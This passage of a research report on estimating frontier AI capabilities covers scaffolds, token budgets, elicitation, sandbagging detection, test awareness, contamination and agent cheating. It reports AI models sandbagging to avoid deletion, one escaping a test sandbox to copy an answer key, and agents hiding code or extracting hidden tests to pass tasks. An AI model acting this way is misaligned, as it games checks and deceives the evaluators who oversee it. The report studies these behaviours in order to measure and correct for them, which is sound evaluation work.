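However, Ndzomga ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, so the result does not show that the best model would stay best in a different scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the reliability of both system and model rankings across nine benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Agreement between the model rankings from different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough, because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

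Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. A leaderboard therefore shows which tested system did best, but identifying the best model requires results from several scaffolds and benchmarks.

A scaffold can also contribute so much to a score that the score is poor evidence of the model's own ability. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, using four benchmarks about what people believe or want. The strong models could study 5% of the questions and their answers. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, mainly by sorting questions by type, moving the reasoning into ordinary code and enforcing the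 answer format. Enforcing the format reveals ability that the model already had, but code written for one benchmark's question types does not, and it may be useless elsewhere. Scores from scaffolds built for general use are therefore better evidence about the frontier than scores from scaffolds tuned to the test.

### How much a larger budget helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on inference compute. It tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per try. In half of the tries, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right. When a model's working notes grew too long, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary.

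The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where published budgets vary. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
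| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench may have more to gain than its result suggests, because its budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. All ten models in a related set of hacking challenges were also still improving at their limit of 50 million tokens. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it rests on 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

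A token budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of the newer models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models generally solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more reliably, but did not always need fewer tokens.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Programmers can often get this feedback by running tests, but a doctor giving advice usually can't. Even when the model got no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a try as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Their main figures therefore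 best fit work where something outside the model can pick out the right answer.

A study compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the chance that at least one run succeeded from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. A tester who keeps using the method that worked best on older models may therefore underestimate new ones.

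### From a curve to a correction

To turn such results into a correction, an estimator can plot the score against effort, with each step along the horizontal axis representing a tenfold increase. Effort is usually tokens or dollars, but it could be the hours that engineers spend improving a scaffold. The next step is to check whether the curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

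growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau.

Suppose that a company published a score of 42% for a model using 1 million tokens per task, and that an outside tester then gets these results:

| Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 42% |
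| 5 million | 48% |
| 10 million | 50% |

At the limit, the score is still rising by 2 / 0.301, or nearly 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so it has not plateaued. The correction to the published score is 8 points, and the estimator should report "50% at 10 million tokens, still rising". For a user who could use ten times as many tokens, extending the line would raise the upper end of the range to about 57%. The lower end stays the same because the model has already scored 50%, subject to the usual sampling error.

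These percentages still have to be converted to the chosen scale. In METR's time-horizon formula with β = 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success. Going from 42% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.38, and going from 42% to 57% multiplies them by 1.83. A model with a 4-hour horizon at 1 million tokens would therefore have a horizon of about 5.5 hours at 10 million and 7.3 hours at 100 million. With the flatter slope of 0.6 that METR's figures implied for Opus 4.6, the horizons would be 6.8 and 11 hours. This assumes that a larger budget improves the odds equally at every task length. It probably helps more on long tasks, which are more likely to exhaust a small budget.

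If the last two scores had been 49.9% and 50%, the curve would have levelled off, and the upper end could stay much closer to 50%. It should still be somewhat above 50%, because a plateau applies only to the method tested. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and caution that a different one might have produced further gains, even on HealthBench.

The right budget depends on the purpose of the estimate. A few dollars per task may be realistic for everyday office use but far too little for a government worried about well-funded attackers. AI companies can afford much larger budgets than most outside testers, so if performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the estimate is less certain for the internal frontier than for the public one.

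### How much ability is still untapped

Researchers disagree about how large the remaining elicitation gap is. Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. RL works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

One view is that RL has already drawn out most of what models can do on such tasks. Companies now train their models on huge numbers of these tasks, which teaches the models to plan, check and retry without a carefully designed prompt. An outside tester with a few weeks to improve a scaffold is unlikely to add much. For comparison, Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others.

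RL may need to change very little in a model to improve its performance. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after RL on 120 problems from a US mathematics competition. RL raised its score on a single try from 10% to 19%. They then had the original model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's choice of the next word or word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred about 4% of the time and recovered 90% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35% of the improvement.

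The result suggests that the original model already had most of the necessary skills but often made a wrong choice along the way. It does not show that anyone could have identified the right choices without the trained model, which Zhang and colleagues had to consult at every step.

Another test gives the original model and the RL-trained model hundreds of tries at each problem. If the original eventually solves as many problems as the trained one, RL has mainly made existing ability more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier study often found this pattern with standard RL. The paper's explanation is that a problem the model never solves earns no reward, so the model learns nothing from it. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit.

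*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RL can create new abilities, by improving simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem on 0.6% of tries. Raising each step to 95% would bring that to 60%. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition. For an estimate of the frontier, it matters more whether someone can get the higher success rate now or only after further training.

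People who expect a large remaining gap point out that users kept discovering new abilities in older models long after release. Companies also tend to move on to the next model before fully exploring the current one. The fact that nobody can name a better method today is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Each view fits part of the evidence. Newer models benefit less from many separate tries, as one would expect if RL had turned occasional successes into reliable ones. But the curves that were still rising at 10 million tokens show that ordinary testing leaves some ability unused, even on checkable tasks. So a sensible estimate would make a small correction for a well-tested coding model at a normal budget, and a larger one for the same model at a very high budget.

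Success on messy work is hard to check, so RL has less feedback to learn from. Engineers have also put far more effort into coding agents than into, for example, agents that run a shop. Poor results on messy work may therefore reflect weak elicitation, a real lack of ability or both. One cautious approach is to assume that with ideal elicitation, a model could do messy tasks as well as it does comparable checkable ones. If its measured time horizon were 2 hours on messy tasks and 10 hours on checkable ones, the estimate for messy work would range from 2 to 10 hours.

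The upper figure is an assumption and may be much too high. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. The approach also fails for skills, such as persuasion, that have no closely related task whose results can be checked.

### When a failed attempt sets a limit

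When testers try hard to get a model to do something and fail, they often want to conclude that it cannot do it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what must be true for that conclusion to hold.

The testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well be better at it than the lone criminals who might misuse a model, but they could not outmatch everyone in the world who might experiment with a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public.

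A test result also holds only while the model and the way people use it stay the same. A new scaffold published later could make it obsolete. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can then repeat the test and add restrictions, but one that has released the weights cannot recall them. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability that seems dangerous.

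If the testers used fine-tuning, the training must have rewarded the model's best work. Training the model to copy human examples may not do that, because models sometimes do better with methods that people would not use. Redwood Research notes that in one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. The testers also need enough training examples, and these must resemble the final test. If they train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five, training might bring out the model's full ability on the first five but leave it underperforming on one of the others. If the two sets are nearly identical, however, the model may learn the skill during training instead of showing an ability it already had. The testers must also assume that the model is not deliberately hiding the ability in a way that survives fine-tuning.

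If any of these assumptions is doubtful, a failed attempt makes the ability less likely but does not rule it out. Even if they all hold, fifty failures in fifty independent attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 6%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

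## Checking whether a model is holding back

A model may score below its ability even with a good scaffold and a generous budget. It may refuse a task because of its safety training, sandbag (deliberately underperform), or act differently because it suspects it is being tested. Each of these requires a different correction to the score, while a lack of ability requires none, so an estimator has to work out which one caused a low score.

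### Telling the explanations apart

Refusals are the easiest form of holding back to spot, because they usually appear in the transcript and cluster in sensitive subjects such as biology and hacking. Suppose a model passes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, fails 30% and refuses 20%. Without refusals, it would score between 50% and 70%. If it did as well on the refused tasks as on the others, it would score 62.5% (50/80), but the refused tasks may well be harder than average.

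Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a version of the model without the safeguards, a practice that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Sometimes a company offers two versions with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which also block some harmless requests. Mythos's scores are therefore the better guide to the model's ability in those fields.

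Sandbagging is harder to spot because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers would have to compare the score with the model's true ability, which they may not know. The paper instead compares the model's answers with and without a note warning that a high score will lead to some of its abilities being removed. A model that can't do the task should do equally badly both times, so a clear drop with the note suggests sandbagging. The researchers had told the model to underperform on dangerous tests, so their results don't show how often models sandbag unprompted.

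A multiple-choice score well below chance is another clue that a model is holding back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this test from neuropsychologists, who use it to check whether patients are faking poor memory or other problems. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

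This check failed on small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. For example, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. This kind of bias is also a warning sign, but a model that scores 50% when it could have scored 80% may show neither sign.

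If a model is reacting to a suspected test, its score should change when testers make the same task look more or less like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such reactions can make testers overestimate or underestimate the property they are measuring.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

To find out which methods uncover sandbagging, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

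Fine-tuning worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Training on solutions from a weaker model, which were often wrong, recovered only part of the hidden performance, no matter how many were used. This could be a problem at the frontier, where a model's hidden abilities may exceed those of the people writing the examples. Without good solutions, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the hidden performance, but only if the model's starting attempts were good enough.

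*The Elicitation Game* (2025) later reused password-locked models, as did an exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). In that exercise, one team prepared five models, and the auditors did not know which were underperforming. Two models performed below their ability, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

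The auditors spent 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, and classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. One of the honest models, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. An estimator who expects every new model to follow the trend could also mistake ordinary failures for holding back.

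The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, and could now also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution revealed that Cedar was holding back, but the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed it would have worked. The table combines results from the game and the later analysis.

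| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8-point gain on hacking | Many false alarms |
| Looking for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Clear signal | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain | – |
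| Training on one solution from a different test | Large gains in most cases | Little use | Some gains |
| Training on one solution from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery | Some gains, including two of 10 points |

A large gain after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. The full gain still counts toward an estimate of the frontier if the people of interest could fine-tune the model the same way.

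### What these models can and cannot show

Password-locked models are useful for exposing weak methods. Since reading transcripts and trying prompts failed to expose Cedar, an ordinary-looking transcript cannot rule out sandbagging in a real model. A method that works on password-locked models may not work on real ones. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. A model with such goals might also resist the training used to remove the sandbagging. But it might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, which a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to do.

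The exercise was also too small to give reliable detection rates. It involved one team of auditors and ten specially made models across the main game and an earlier practice round. Both of the main game's sandbagging models came from the same original model. The tests also had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended work.

Above all, these experiments cannot show how often sandbagging arises in ordinary training, because the researchers induced it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this developer-induced, as opposed to model-initiated, sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This case shows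 that model-initiated sandbagging can happen, but not that it is common. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that the company's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Published figures for recent Claude models range from 2% to 96%, partly because they count different things:

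| Model | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | Evaluations that the model correctly identified |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Audit transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape something it did |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | 96% | Test runs in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |

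The figures for Opus 4.6 come from AISI's testing, as IAPS reports. Opus 4.6's predecessor identified evaluations slightly less often, 72% of the time, but disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Counting only open statements of awareness would therefore have suggested that awareness fell between the two models, when it probably rose.

The 43% figure comes from Anthropic and appears in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored the evidence. The same measure gave 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

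AISI published the 96% figure in December 2026, alongside UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure includes every run in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it was sure or acted on it. The test measured alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend, not capability.

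Models' awareness that they are being tested has risen over time. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

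*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found at least three that were only weakly linked to each other, including an internal signal and a tendency to recognise benchmark formats. A model that ranks high on one measure may therefore rank low on another.

### Why awareness need not lower a score

A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them, but recognising a test doesn't give it a reason to sandbag. Students who know they are taking an exam usually try harder, and developers typically reward models for scoring well on graded tasks.

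Most of the direct evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has little effect on capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with public weights by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had little causal effect on its benchmark behavior. It also cites a study that found models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Models that state an intention to do badly may also fail to act on it. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on coding tasks, then produced correct code.

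These findings may not apply to the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut about as often with the line (53% of runs) as without it (57%), but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they concern the model's conduct, not its ability. If the shortcut would have earned a pass, a model that avoided it would score lower despite being just as capable. But if one version can react so differently from the previous one, experiments on older models are weak evidence about newer ones.

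cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but gives little or no indication of how that changes its behavior. Without the direction and size of the effect, an estimator cannot turn either 43% or 96% into a correction.

### What to ask for and how much to add

An estimator with some access to a company should ask for a version of the model without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, and its raw reasoning traces (the text it writes while working through a task). These requests are realistic for at least some outsiders, since METR received raw traces in its pilot exercise with four companies. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to a model's internal activity, because its awareness of being tested may not appear in its written reasoning.

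Each kind of access covers a weakness in the others. A version that never refuses can still underperform on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model only to stop refusing openly could produce hidden underperformance. Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging without revealing that it was there. A reasoning trace may reveal a plan to underperform, but finding no such plan is only modest reassurance, especially as AISI finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

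Fine-tuning results are easier to interpret when testers also fine-tune a model they already trust. Suppose training on a few correct solutions raises the suspect model's score by 15 points and the trusted model's by 10. The 5-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the suspect model was holding back, although gains vary so much among honest models that the true figure could be zero. If the elicitation correction already includes the full 15 points, those 5 need no separate correction.

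For refusals, the right correction is the difference between the two versions' scores. It may be large in biology or hacking and is probably close to zero in mathematics. If only the public version is available, the correction can be at most the share of tasks it refused, as in the earlier example.

The evidence on sandbagging is a reason to extend the upper end of the estimated range, but it does not justify raising the central estimate of a model's general ability. If an estimator gave sandbagging a 5% chance and expected it to hide 20 points, the average effect would be only 1 point. The same applies to a high rate of test awareness alone. Extending the range matters particularly for dangerous abilities, where a model might have something to gain from a low score. If nobody has fine-tuned the model on a test of a dangerous ability, a score of 40% could be reported as "40%, or perhaps 60%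 if the model is sandbagging".

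## Discounting scores raised by leaked test items and cheating

Unlike weak elicitation and sandbagging, contamination and cheating make a score too high. Correcting for them is difficult because evaluators have to work out how many of the affected tasks the model would have passed anyway.

### How test items reach a model

Test items leak most directly through training data. Companies train models on text and code from across the web, and many benchmarks consist of public material. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, takes its 500 software bugs from 12 open-source projects whose fixes anyone can download. Filtering out exact copies of test items isn't enough. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which rephrased or translated items got past such filters, and a fairly small model trained on them matched far larger ones.

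A developer can also train on problems that closely resemble a benchmark's items without using the items themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". It is harder to correct for than a leak because practice on similar problems can teach a real skill while still raising the benchmark score more than performance on other tasks.

An agent with internet access may find the answers during the test. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model got out of a cybersecurity test environment, copied the benchmark's answer key from a public website and read off the solution. Filtering the training data would not have prevented this.

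Scores can also rise without any leak if a developer chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark results. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each takes a 100-question test. Each score would have a standard error of 4 points. If those errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, 6 points above its true rate. The real effect is usually smaller, because similar versions tend to miss the same questions.

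### How much leaks can add

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four open base models, meaning models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after answering. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval along with their reference solutions, in one case including a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

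The paper then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points.

Marking every leaked item wrong is a harsh correction, since the model might have solved many of them anyway. The paper's figures also allow a milder correction, which compares ERNIE's score on the leaked items with its score on the rest. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results.

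| Benchmark | Share of items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Score on leaked items | Score on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |

If the leaked GSM8K items were as hard as the others, and the others had not leaked, the leak would have added about 5 points to the original score, far less than the 74 points that the harsh correction removes. But the paper counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, so some of the others may have leaked too, and the true inflation could be well above 5 points.

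For agents, a common check is to alter familiar tasks slightly and see whether the score falls. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, does this with 89 software tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of each drop may be due to the altered tasks being harder. Testers could measure that effect with a model that had never seen the originals, but such a model is hard to find.

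There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen leaked test items. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one task. An AI judge made these counts, and some of the statements may have been good guesses. For example, when asked for its instructions on a task to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, which a musician might have guessed. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model kept following the old rule, which is less likely to be explained by guessing.

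These striking cases may not be typical. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination raised most of their scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order. If every model gains equally from a leaked benchmark, a capabilities index is little affected, because the benchmark is rated as easier and the models stay roughly the same distance apart. However, models released before the leak gain nothing from it, so a leak that spreads over time will look like progress and inflate a nowcast that adds estimated progress to an old score.

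### What each check misses

Testers can detect contamination by writing a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that does much worse on the new questions has probably seen the old ones. Matching the difficulty exactly is hard, so testers also need a control, such as models known not to have seen the old questions. CleanScore's audits use a private bank of questions for this purpose.

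This kind of comparison can miss models trained on near copies of the test. The study of 47 models checked its measure on 74 small models trained under known conditions. *CleanScore* reports a value of +0.187 for models trained on the test itself and −0.012 for those trained only on legitimate practice material. The value for models trained on a paraphrase of the test was −0.091, so an auditor looking for a positive value would have passed them as clean.

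Another approach is to test the model on questions written after its training ended, such as those from a new mathematics competition. This rules out leaks through training data if the company has given the correct date, but an agent could still find the answers online during the test. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check on frontier models, which compares benchmarks to see whether scores on one rose unusually after that benchmark's release. Such a rise could mean that the items leaked, or that developers had begun training on that type of problem.

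Keeping a test private stops its items from spreading across the web, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that scores can still be inflated in other ways. Developers can train on similar problems, and every test run sends the questions to the company that hosts the model. For its private tasks, METR requires the hosts of open models not to retain any data.

If a benchmark has both public and private items, a model's results can be compared with and without the public ones. In METR's suite, 34 of the 228 tasks are public, with a request that nobody train on them. METR found that leaving out the public tasks usually changed a model's 50% time horizon by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell much more, as described earlier. The 80% horizons changed more, and fell somewhat for most recent models.

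For most models, then, leaked METR tasks justify little or no correction to the 50% horizon. Comparing public and private results does not rule out training on similar tasks, which would raise both. Even a little of this training could matter, because few tasks determine each part of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

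### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark until early 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some of the tasks.

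The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that was not in the instructions. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

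Leaked solutions distort scores more when the tests check for requirements that the task doesn't state. A model that hasn't seen the original code has little chance of guessing such a requirement, but one that has seen it may remember. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew about a required parameter from the software's release notes. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may reflect memory more than skill.

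OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. This time the problem was broken tasks, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates made up about 30% of the benchmark. An automated review put the share at 27.4%, and human reviewers put it at 34.1%.

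The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks were broken, at least 8 to 14 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete work could pass, and a model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements of others. Anyone who has to use old scores from either benchmark should give little weight to differences among the highest scores.

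### Why open models look closer on public tests

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the ECI. Another analysis put the lag at eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and four to six months on nine public ones.

That analysis timed how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. For most benchmarks, it set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and recorded when a closed model and then an open one first crossed it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

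The fairest comparison is between the private and public results within this analysis, since Epoch's figure comes from a different method. A gap in points also has no fixed equivalent in months, because the frontier does not advance at a steady rate. Epoch gives the average gap as 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, about twice the lag that Epoch reports.

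The private lag is longer by about four months, taking the middle of each range. This is what one would expect if the developers of open models had trained on leaked items or tuned their models to public tests more than closed developers had. But there are other possible explanations:

- The private benchmarks may test different skills. All three of the reasoning benchmarks, where open models were furthest behind, were private.
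- Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and errors by those hosts can lower scores.
- Some "private" tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to some of the items in FrontierMath, for example, which may have helped closed models.
- Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early through luck.

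This kind of luck also affects public benchmarks, so it explains the longer lag on private ones only if the imbalance is greater on private ones. The other three explanations could directly account for part of the difference.

The comparison also doesn't show how inflated the closed models' own scores are. If public tests made open models look four months more advanced than they are and didn't inflate closed models' scores at all, the measured lag would be four months shorter on public tests than on private ones. The difference would be the same if public tests made open models look seven months more advanced and closed models three. An estimator can therefore use the private lag as the main figure for open models, with the public lag as the optimistic end of the range. Closed models set the frontier, so correcting the estimate of the frontier itself requires separate checks on those models.

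### When an agent passes without doing the task

Models can cheat even when no test items have leaked. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In its intermediate submissions for one METR task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

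Cheating is common enough on long tasks to change capability estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on its pilot exercise with four AI companies, describes agents cheating in a substantial minority of their apparent successes on long tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives METR's figure as 16%. This is a minimum, because reviewers can count only the cheating they notice.

Suppose a model appears to pass half of a set of 16-hour tasks, but 16% of those passes are illegitimate. Its real success rate is then 42%. Under METR's formula, that would reduce its time horizon from 16 hours to about 12 if the slope β is 1, or to about 9 if β is 0.6.

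This deduction applies only to results that nobody has checked for cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to flag suspicious runs, which several people then examine. Its standard method counts confirmed cheating as failure, so subtracting another 16% from its published horizons would correct for the same cheating twice.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with unusually good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold, so the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with detected cheating.

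Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It passes four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. With β = 1, its horizon is 16 hours times the ratio of passes to failures.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Hypothetical model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 16 × 4/6 = 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
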